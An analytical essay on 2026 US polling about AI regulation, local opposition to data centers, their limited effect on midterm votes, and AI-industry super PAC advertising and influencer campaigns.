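| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | Feb. 2026 | 65% | 53% |

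Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in federal regulation of AI until Trump took office, when the order reversed. Democrats' confidence fell by 20 points, but the national total changed by only five because Republicans' confidence rose. Much of this shift is surely a judgment of the president, but the figures on companies suggest that not all of it is. Voters' opinions of AI developers also split by party after the election, when many of the industry's leaders had become friendly with the new administration.

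General attitudes to AI followed a similar path. Republicans were more worried than Democrats until 2023, but by June 2025 about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI. In the daily survey behind *Support for AI Development* (2024), average Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The report suggests that people may back powerful new technologies more when their own party holds power. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2026, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring some Republicans.

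Republicans did not turn against AI regulation during 2026, which suggests that voters were not simply following Trump. The share of Republicans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little rose from 53 percent in the spring to 58 percent in the summer, though the increase may be due to chance.

Annenberg's researchers stress how little AI divides the parties. They asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on the economy, inflation and immigration.

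The finding is true but weaker than it sounds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's full results show a 66-point gap on prescription drug costs, so AI ties for the smallest gap with an issue the parties have fought over for decades. A question that names Harris and Trump also mostly measures opinions of the two candidates. A more telling result is that 24 percent said the two would have done about the same on AI, the largest such share for any of the eight issues. Many voters had not yet learned which view each party was supposed to hold. In September, 39 percent of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent Republicans.

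Republican voters also treat AI as an exception to their usual views on regulation. Demand Progress, a progressive group that opposes preemption, polled 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025 and asked two almost identical questions, one about AI and one about business in general (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). On business in general, 61 percent of Republicans worried more about too much government regulation and 25 percent about too little. On AI, 62 percent worried more about too little and 24 percent about too much. The AI question came first, which may have exaggerated the contrast. But the same people answered both questions, so an unusual sample cannot easily explain such a large difference.

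*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article by University of Massachusetts Amherst researchers published in the Cobb County Courier, reported that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. That gap is real, though modest for American politics. Like some other accounts, the article treats party affiliation as irrelevant, reporting that party had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for other characteristics, including ideology. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology also removes much of the difference between the parties.

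### Data centers and the missing middle answer

Two polls from March 2026 differ on whether most Americans oppose local data centers. Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone from 2 to 18 March and found that 71 percent opposed a data center for AI in their area, while 27 percent favored one. Annenberg asked about new local data centers the same month and found 49 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor.

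The results differ almost entirely because the polls offered different answer choices. Gallup (2026) let people choose among strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose and strongly oppose. Annenberg also let them say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30 percent did, which shows how many had only a slight opinion or none. Among people who took a side, 72 percent in Gallup's poll and 70 percent in Annenberg's were opposed.

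Many of those people soon made up their minds. When Annenberg asked again in June and July, opposition had risen from 49 to 61 percent and support had fallen from 21 to 14, the clearest shift in any of the 2026 polling on AI. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39 to 54 percent. The 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed both times shifted by about as much as the full sample, so a change in the sample can't explain the result.

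Voters' reasons for opposing data centers go beyond the electricity bills that politicians of both parties prefer to talk about. In a follow-up survey, half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centers consume, naming water and energy equally often. About a fifth mentioned higher bills or other economic harm. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also found that data centers were less welcome than nuclear power plants, which 53 percent opposed. Among people who favored a data center, 55 percent cited jobs.

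Some opposition to data centers may be opposition to AI itself. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. In the poll, 57 percent supported banning local data centers, but support fell to 38 percent when mandatory standards for AI were offered as another choice. Only 6 percent wanted to allow data centers with no AI rules. The 57 percent is fair evidence of support for stopping construction, but about a third of those people would apparently have accepted something else.

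### Specific rules and what they cost

Large majorities often support particular safety rules. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent of adults wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent reviews before release. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reported that 72 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety tests in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Few people object to testing a dangerous product when the cost isn't mentioned. These figures show that legislators would offend few voters by requiring safety tests, but not whether voters have considered what the tests should cover or who should pay for them.

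Support also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. The AI Policy Institute reported that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. When the only choices were a temporary ban and no rules at all, the ban won by 63 to 17. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, a 2024 experiment on deceptive uses of AI, asked for a plain yes or no. Among 1,477 participants who on average rated Republicans far above Democrats, 41 percent agreed that powerful AI systems should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". The experiment gave some participants information about deceptive campaigning, which may have raised that figure.

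The industry's main objection to these rules is that they would slow American companies and help China. Most voters who hear this objection still choose regulation. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters favored careful development, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. Swartz presents this result as a direct answer to Trump, Cruz and Sacks in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

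Most Americans still think it is important for the United States to lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults found a similar total of 77 percent, with 43 percent calling American leadership extremely or very important and 34 percent calling it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54 percent to 34 percent). Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* also found that 36 percent of people thought China was ahead, while 12 percent thought the United States was. Warnings that regulation would end America's lead may not worry people who think the country has already lost it.

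Polls like these can still exaggerate the preference for safety. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which made regulation sound like the status quo, although few federal rules on AI existed. Few people will tell an interviewer that they want less safety. Lundgren and Tallberg instead ran a conjoint experiment, in which they showed people pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. By varying these features independently and at random, the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices without asking anyone directly to rank safety against innovation.

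Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. These are shares of choices, not of people, so they aren't directly comparable with Gallup's 80 and 9. But they suggest a solid preference that other considerations could sometimes outweigh. The preference was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries, and it did not vary with how far left or right people placed themselves.

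### Congress or the states

Annenberg's spring survey also asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government and 15 percent chose the states. The other 33 percent were not sure, though nearly everyone in the survey had an opinion on whether the government had done enough to regulate AI.

Advocates on both sides nevertheless claimed large majorities. Four organizations polled the public in November 2025, when Republican leaders in the House were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, wanted a single national policy, while Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, wanted to keep state laws. YouGov, a polling company, asked its own question. The results of TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the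 Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* and YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025) seem hard to reconcile.

| Poll | Sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, 22–24 Nov. | 1,978 registered voters | A single national AI development policy, or 50 states "mandating" their own | 71% national, 29% states |
| Demand Progress, 24–25 Nov. | 2,257 likely voters | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52% yes, 35% no |
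| Institute for Family Studies, Nov. | American voters, polled with YouGov | Whether Congress should block state regulation through a military spending bill | 57% oppose, 19% support |
| YouGov, 26 Nov. | 14,928 adults | Whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws | Five answers, none above 30% |

TechNet's poll offered no option for people who were unsure or who wanted both national and state rules. Before the question, respondents had considered whether China might be winning the AI race and whether a single national standard would keep the United States competitive. After answering, they heard many more arguments for a national standard and almost none against it. When the pollster repeated the question at the end, support for a national policy had risen only from 71 to 75 percent.

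TechNet also misreported one of its own results. Its summary says that 68 percent thought state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", a role people would much more readily deny to state and local governments.

Demand Progress made similar choices in the other direction. Its respondents had just answered questions about whether they trusted technology companies and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy. The Institute for Family Studies combined two complaints in one question, one about preemption itself and one about including it in a military spending bill. A person might accept preemption but still dislike seeing it in that bill.

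Most voters would like Congress to lead on AI regulation, but most would not stop states from acting in the meantime, so voters can consistently agree with both campaigns. In June 2026, an AI Policy Institute poll offered a third choice, letting states act until Congress passed federal rules. Half of voters chose it, while 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely and 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. This was also an advocate's poll, but its question comes closest to the choice that Congress faced. The most popular answer is close to Public First's position.

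Republicans are more open to preemption if a federal standard comes with it. Demand Progress asked whether a national standard should be the only one or a minimum that states could exceed. Voters overall preferred a minimum by 53 to 34 percent, but Republicans preferred a single standard by 46 to 38 percent. Leading the Future's position therefore had some support among Republican voters, even in a poll its opponents had paid for.

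### What a party label does

Party labels can shift opinions about who should regulate AI. When Demand Progress asked without naming a party, Republicans favored letting states make AI laws, 47 percent to 41. A later question told respondents that Republicans in Congress wanted to block state AI laws through the defense bill and that Democrats objected, and it gave each party's argument. Republicans then sided with their party, 44 percent to 32. Among Democrats, support for letting states make AI laws grew from 57–30 to 65–16.

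The second question introduced the defense bill and the parties' arguments along with the labels, so the comparison does not isolate the labels' effect. The Institute for Family Studies' poll mentioned a military spending bill but no party, and Trump voters opposed the idea by 43 percent to 25, with the rest unsure. This suggests that Republicans probably came to support preemption because they heard that their party wanted it, or heard the party's argument about innovation and national security, and not because of the defense bill alone.

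The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agreed more strongly with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen. The three statements differed in content, so the comparison can't show whether voters preferred the speaker or the message. A better test would randomly attribute the same statement to different people.

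Views on the general need for regulation seem firmer. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40 percent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said it was very urgent (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2026). Trump had been pressing for light regulation for well over a year by then, yet that combined 77 percent must include many people who voted for him.

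### Britain and the European Union

Americans are more anxious about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys in 25 countries, in which a median of 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was about half in the United States, Italy and Greece.

Americans' views on AI regulation are close to those of Europeans. Among the countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Britain, Germany and the United States had the strongest preference for safety over innovation, with about 2,000 people surveyed in each. People in all three also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. Agreement that AI requires regulation was about as high in the United States as in Britain and somewhat higher than in Germany, where the EU's AI Act already applied in part.

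Germans may have felt less need for new rules because they already had some. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European survey data, supports that explanation, though it did not compare countries. It found that whether people thought EU regulation was adequate was among the best predictors of whether they supported legal requirements for AI, and that party cues alone did not explain their views. The clearest difference between Americans and Europeans was that British and German respondents preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference.

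## Did AI change how people voted in 2026?

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and on the same day voters in ten states sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, treated the two results as parts of one revolt in which voters "fought back against tech oligarchs". A week later Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1 percent, among the reasons voters gave for their choice (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

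A voter may dislike data centers without caring much about them, or may care a great deal and still vote for the same party as always. Political scientists call the weight an issue carries in a voter's choice its salience, which is separate from the voter's opinion on the issue. There is very strong evidence that voters disliked local data centers, fairly good evidence that many thought the issue important, and weak evidence that it changed who won.

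### What the pollsters asked

Most of the exit-poll figures on data centers come from a single survey. According to ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026), the research company SSRS contacted likely voters just before the election, then went back to those who had not yet voted. It combined their responses with traditional exit polls of people leaving polling places in some states, and weighted the results to match the actual vote. The weighting corrects the balance between the parties, but people may still be mistaken about their own motives.

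CBS, NBC, ABC, CNN, Fox, MS NOW and the Associated Press all used this survey, according to Verasight, which supplied 52,414 of the interviews with registered voters. The two networks that reported that data centers mattered to most voters were therefore reporting the same finding. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) puts the AP's sample at about 80,000 voters in all 50 states.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in that survey, but not the most crucial issue. Reason pointed out that this majority combines voters who called data centers crucial with those who called them a major factor. Counting only voters who answered "crucial," the cost of living reached roughly half in the AP's poll, and government corruption reached a similar share, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said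 Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

According to a headline republished as EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), 56 percent of voters cited AI in their vote. The figure probably comes from the same question, in which case "AI" is too broad a description. A voter may object to the noise of a data center's cooling fans without having an opinion about AI.

Other pollsters asked for a single top concern. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, and its figure was 1 percent. Mills gives no sample size, exact wording or sponsor for Cygnal's survey, so its result deserves less confidence than NBC's, though the two are close.

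After the election, Hart Research polled voters in battleground districts for Climate Power, a clean energy advocacy group that wants data centers to pay for their own clean energy. The voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). They also agreed, by 56 to 20 percent, that Trump and Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people. The article relies on Climate Power's memo and doesn't give the sample size or the full questions.

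| Poll | Paid for by | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter Poll by SSRS, used by CBS News and the AP | News organizations | About 80,000 voters (AP) | How big a factor AI data centers were | Over half said crucial or major |
| NBC News, October, in Reason | NBC News | Voters nationwide | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal, November, in Mills | Not reported | Not reported | What drove the vote | 1% AI |
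| Hart Research, November, in NJTODAY.NEWS | Climate Power | Battleground voters, number not reported | Which party had the advantage on AI data centers | Democrats by 21 points |

### How 1 percent and over half can both be right

In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, the cost of living is the top issue for 50, President Trump for 30, health care for 19 and data centers for one. A pollster who asks each of them to name one issue will report that 1 percent chose data centers.

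The pollster then asks the same people whether data centers were a major factor in their vote, and 55 say yes. These are the one person who ranked data centers first and 54 who ranked them lower. The two results are consistent because the earlier question counted only each person's top issue, while people can say yes to this one no matter how many other issues were important to them. Naming the issue also reminds people of it, which probably raises the number who say yes.

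Neither result measures how many votes data centers changed. Suppose 35 of the 55 would have voted Democratic anyway, 17 would have voted Republican anyway, and three switched from Republican to Democratic because of data centers. Three switches out of 100 voters move the margin by six points, enough to decide many close elections. Yet all three may have named the cost of living as their top issue, perhaps choosing on data centers because they thought both candidates were equally bad on prices. The one person who named data centers may have been a loyal Democrat who would have voted the same way regardless.

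The share of votes that AI changed could therefore be higher or lower than the 1 percent of voters who put it first. A very large effect is unlikely, though, because an issue that changed a tenth of votes would probably come first for more than 1 percent of voters.

Issues also overlap. Someone who is angry about an electricity bill and blames a data center for it may still tell a pollster that the top issue is the cost of living. Reason makes this argument to explain why 3 percent understates the backlash, and adds that almost nobody would have named data centers in 2024. Some discontent also doesn't fit clearly under any listed issue. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the Newsweek webinar where Buchanan spoke that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

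### From disliking data centers to changing a vote

Ten days before the election, CNBC published a poll in which 63 percent of the electorate did not want an AI data center nearby and 13 percent supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). In the exit polls, big majorities opposed local construction nationally and in every state with a close Senate race.

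Showing that the issue mattered to people is harder, because they tend to overstate how many issues they weigh. Cygnal's respondents ranked AI last among their reasons for voting. But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, Buchanan said. Many voters apparently wanted action on AI but did not choose a candidate for that reason.

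CBS News reported that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most voters who opposed them backed Democratic candidates. But most opponents could easily have backed Democrats even if data centers changed no votes. In the CNBC poll, 80 percent of Democrats opposed a nearby data center. At that rate, if an electorate of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans had 63 opponents, 40 would be Democrats and 23 would be Republicans. If everyone voted for their own party, the opponents would favor Democrats by 40 to 23.

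Most Republican voters in the exit polls opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Their opposition seldom outweighed their party loyalty, though some may have had no reason to switch because their Republican candidate agreed with them.

Hart's poll comes closest to measuring a change. Climate Power said neither party had an advantage on data centers in August, so Democrats gained 21 points on the issue in about three months. Candidates' campaigning may have caused some of that, but people who decide to support a party for other reasons often start to prefer it on smaller issues too. Separating the two effects would require knowing how much Democrats gained over the same months on issues nobody was campaigning on.

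Some evidence suggests that data centers were a poor issue for Democrats. Operatives from both parties told the New York Post before the election that messages against data centers were performing badly. An analysis cited by Reason found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason argues that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats could not easily stand out by opposing them. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to run such advertisements, which would produce the same pattern even if the advertisements helped them.

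### The governors' races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Data centers might have been expected to matter most in the elections for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Many data centers are being built in all three states, and in each one a Democrat who took a hard line on them ended long Republican control of the office, PBS News reported. Governors also have power over data centers, since they can sign or veto limits on tax breaks and many appoint utility regulators.

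The three results fit the theory that data centers won votes, but they fit other theories equally well. Two governors became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached: Greg Abbott, the Texas Republican, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Pennsylvania Democrat who had courted data center companies, who won. Party predicts those results better than either man's record on data centers. Mamo, who pointed out both shifts, took them as signs of public resistance but said he had not seen the governors' private polling.

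A better test would be to compare a candidate with other Democrats on the same ballot. If a state's Democratic candidates for the House did eight points better than in 2022 and its Democratic candidate for governor did 12 points better, the extra four points might be due to the latter's stance on data centers, although they could also reflect the candidate's appeal or a weak opponent. If the candidate for governor also gained eight points, there would be no extra gain to attribute to that stance.

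In Texas, another Democrat, James Talarico, won the Senate race against a different Republican. That suggests the two Democrats won for a shared reason, such as their party label in a year when the president was unpopular. But the backlash against data centers could also have helped both, since commentators had argued before the election that it was helping Talarico.

Ohio provides the most evidence on whether AI changed votes. It has more than 200 operating data centers, and 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new ones in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Sherrod Brown, the Democrat whom the crypto industry had spent $40 million to defeat in 2024, won his race to return to the Senate. He made data centers a central part of his campaign and called his Republican opponent,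 Jon Husted, "the face of data centers."

CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed data centers in their community voted for Brown, as did those who thought the economy was bad. If Ohio resembled the rest of the country, these were largely the same people. Even in 2024, when Trump carried Ohio easily, Brown would have won if 2% of voters had switched to him. After coming that close in a bad year for Democrats, he could expect to win in a good one regardless of what he said about data centers.

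### A national swing to the Democrats

The main rival explanation is that voters were unhappy with Trump and the economy. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002, so Democrats could have expected to gain seats in 2026 even without the data center proposals.

In the AP's poll, about four in ten voters said they meant their vote for Congress to oppose Trump, while another four in ten said he was not a factor. CBS News (2026) found that people who said the economy was bad voted Democratic for the House. For the second election in a row, most voters said inflation had been a hardship for them. People who said so helped elect Trump in 2024 and turned against his party in 2026.

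Pollsters who worked with the winning side reported similar findings. Navigator Research's *A Winning Democratic Focus Attracted New and Old Voters Alike* (2026), based on a survey of 3,000 midterm voters, found that people who voted against Republicans saw them as "yes men" to Trump who wanted to cut programs that working families depend on. Its main findings were about Trump and public programs, even though Navigator's progressive partners might have been pleased to credit a revolt against technology companies. Edwards-Levy's *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (2026) likewise describes Democratic voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most.

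Democrats also won Senate seats in Iowa and North Carolina. The breadth of their gains doesn't rule out data centers as a cause, because opposition to data centers was also widespread. That opposition could have hurt the president's party everywhere, especially since Trump was, according to Reason, perhaps the only national politician still praising data centers.

Data centers could also have added to the anger about prices. In Hart's poll, voters blamed AI data centers for rising energy costs more than they blamed any other cause, including oil and gas companies and Trump. Some of the people who voted on the cost of living were therefore voting partly on data centers, whether or not the blame was fair. But most households spend far more on housing and food than on electricity, so data centers can explain only part of the economic discontent.

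The national swing explains the overall result better than data centers do. The swing would have been large without them, and Reason, which called 2026 a data center election, agrees that it would be silly to attribute such lopsided results to one issue. Data centers probably moved a small number of votes toward Democrats. That could have decided a very close race, but the published polls cannot be used to show that it decided any particular one.

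### What the local votes can and cannot show

The 41 ballot measures avoid one weakness of polls, because many had real consequences. Someone who tells a pollster that they oppose a data center gives up nothing, while a town that bans one gives up the tax revenue. Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, summarizes the count by Ballotpedia, an organization that tracks American elections:

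| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a restriction or a statement of opposition | 27 |
| Rejected a proposal to allow or support data centers | 13 |
| Rejected a proposed review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

About 82 percent of voters in Alhambra, California, voted to ban data centers from the city, as did about 77 percent in Edgewater, Florida. Twelve measures imposed partial bans, and three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, voters gave themselves the final say on certain large developments, including projects that need at least 20 megawatts of power.

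The wording of the questions can't explain these results. Some measures asked voters to allow data centers and others asked them to restrict data centers, so Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts a "no" on allowing them as a vote to restrict them. People often vote no on ballot questions they find confusing, which might explain some of the 13 rejections but not the 27 restrictions that voters approved. Confusion may also have contributed to the one exception, Harwood, where a "no" spared developers an extra review.

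Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Newsweek webinar that opposition in these votes differed little between Democratic and Republican areas. The exit polls showed the same agreement between individual Democratic and Republican voters.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven, about two-thirds of the total between them, so the results are not representative of the country. The measures also involved fewer than 41 separate disputes, because four were rezoning proposals in one Ohio city, Wilmington. Some measures, including several in Illinois, were advisory, so a vote against data centers there was not binding. The categories are also uncertain. Williams reports three full bans in Ohio, while Trapnell lists five communities there that approved outright bans. Reason first counted two exceptions, on the day after the election, while Ballotpedia later counted one.

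Local opponents also played a large part in deciding where votes took place. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) describes one campaign that needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35 percent of local turnout in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529. A community that can meet such a requirement has strong opposition before anyone votes. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a residents' group put a measure on the April ballot requiring voter approval for certain development subsidies above $10 million, and it passed with 66 percent, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Towns that welcome a data center, or have never had a proposal for one, have little reason to hold a vote.

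Some disputes also end before a vote. In Mason, Michigan, residents collected 700 signatures to overturn a data center ordinance they considered too weak, and the city council repealed it. State law also affects which disputes reach voters, because citizens can put their own initiatives on the ballot in only 23 states, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. But the results were uniform before November too, with voters favoring tighter limits in all four measures decided by 11 August, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

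National polls fill some of these gaps. The CNBC survey did not depend on where opponents had collected signatures, and 83 percent of respondents who took a side opposed a nearby data center. Together, the local votes and national polls leave little doubt that most Americans would oppose a data center near their home.

Voters can oppose a local data center without wanting to restrict AI. Nearly 55 percent of the MAGA supporters in the CNBC poll wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. But when CNBC asked about a data center within ten miles of their home, 29 percent supported one and 40 percent opposed it. A member of Congress from a district full of such voters could oppose a local data center and vote against strict AI rules without contradicting most of them.

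## What the advertisements said and who paid for them

Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores because he had written New York's AI safety law, but it attacked him over immigration. Bores used to work for Palantir, a data analysis company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). CNN's Wright reported that the narrator of an advertisement from Think Big, Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races, said "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." NBC News quoted a digital version that called Palantir "Alex Bores' tech company", which could easily leave viewers thinking he owned it. Bores says he quit Palantir because he objected to its work for ICE.

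The attack was strange because the network was telling Democrats to reject a former Palantir employee while taking money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Lonsdale's company gave its $250,000 to the Republican committee, American Mission, so the gift probably did not pay for the Manhattan advertisements.

Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, responded with advertisements accusing "right-wing billionaires" of trying to buy the seat. The advertisements did not have to mention Anthropic, the network's largest known donor. Anthropic says none of its money could go toward elections.

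### Advertisements without AI

Leading the Future began its candidate advertising in late 2025 with one spot in Texas and one in New York, according to a CNN report carried by KION. In Texas it supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded groups were running advertisements there, including one for Gober, that did not mention AI. They could have discussed the data centers going up across the state or the AI rules Congress was debating.

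Some of the network's advertisements did mention AI, but they did not argue for lighter rules. One reminded New Yorkers that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto executive, had spent $100,000 to help Bores win his seat in the state legislature in 2022. "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" it asked (News Times, 2026). The advertisement assumed that voters wanted AI safety and questioned whether Bores was the right person to provide it. Given most Americans' answers to polls about AI, that was a much easier argument to make than the one for overriding state laws.

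Public First could be more direct because its position was popular. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that in February 2026 its non-profit advertised in support of two of Marsha Blackburn's bills, one on children's online safety and the other on AI, and Defending Our Values PAC promoted Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for wanting to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. Blackburn's AI bill was an awkward choice because it was meant to write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in his order against state AI laws, and Public First opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

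These are examples, and the published counts of advertisements by subject do not separate out the AI-funded groups, so they cannot show what share of those groups' advertisements left out AI. An NPR analysis of data from the tracking firm AdImpact, in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), found that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned data centers, less than half a percent of the $10 billion forecast for all midterm advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that more than 70 percent of pro-Republican broadcast airings and half of pro-Democratic ones in House and Senate races from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned the president. An advertisement about Trump or ICE was more typical of the year than one about preemption.

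### Whatever message wins

Defenders of such advertisements usually argue that a super PAC exists to win elections and should use whatever message does so. If Democrats in Manhattan are angrier about ICE than about AI laws, an advertisement about AI laws wastes the donors' money. Candidates choose their subjects the same way, and nobody expects them to explain why they picked health care over trade. Fairshake took the same approach in 2024, when its advertisements against Katie Porter did not mention crypto.

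The two AI networks can also argue that their dispute is hard to explain in a 30-second advertisement. Both support some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to a CNBC article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. They disagree mainly about how far a federal law should override state laws, and most people have no settled opinion on that.

This explains why the groups behave as they do, but it doesn't answer the complaint that voters cannot judge what the sponsor wants. For example, a Manhattan Democrat who dislikes ICE and wants strict rules for AI companies might be persuaded by the Palantir advertisement to vote for someone else, which would help investors who want lighter rules. Even if every word of the advertisement were accurate, it could still mislead her about what was at stake for its sponsors.

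A voter in Manhattan could at least have learned who paid for the advertisements from the news, which closely covered the fight between the committee networks. A voter in a less prominent House primary would mostly have had to rely on the committees' names, such as Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values, which could belong to groups working on almost any issue.

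California requires many advertisements in state races to list their largest donors. Listing only the immediate donors in federal races would be of limited help, because Think Big's largest donor is Leading the Future and Jobs and Democracy's is Public First Action. To tell voters more, an advertisement would have to name the people and companies that fund those organizations, but Public First Action, as a non-profit, does not have to reveal its donors. Its co-founder Brad Carson told CNBC that its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

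### AI money and AI-made advertisements

Spending by the AI industry should not be confused with spending on advertisements made with AI. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican group, paid six figures for a campaign built on a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, singing in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The $79 million that White counted for groups devoted to AI should include Think Big's advertisements about ICE, however they were made, but not the Talarico campaign, which used AI only as a tool to beat a Democrat.

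The two kinds of spending also call for different laws. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign advertisements, though many of the limits apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Those limits would not stop an AI investor from paying for an ordinary attack ad on any subject, and better disclosure of donors would not have prevented the ad that showed a fake Talarico singing.

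### Paying influencers to talk about China

Build American AI, the non-profit in Leading the Future's network, also paid for messages that did not look like advertising. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May 2026 that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese technology. The campaign had offered Lorenz money too. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, reported that a staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans.

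The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, said the vendors had sought left-of-center influencers whose followers were mostly women interested in family and lifestyle. It also said the posts did not disclose who had paid for them. Such an audience would probably distrust an advertisement from AI investors but might listen to someone it already followed. Viewers who come to fear Chinese AI are more likely to accept the argument that state laws hold American companies back.

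Lorenz's account is strong evidence of the campaign's existence and purpose, but much weaker evidence of involvement by OpenAI, which critics often name as the sponsor. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company had no affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had not funded either. In June the company added that its president, Greg Brockman, had donated in a personal capacity and that it did not direct Leading the Future or know about its operations.

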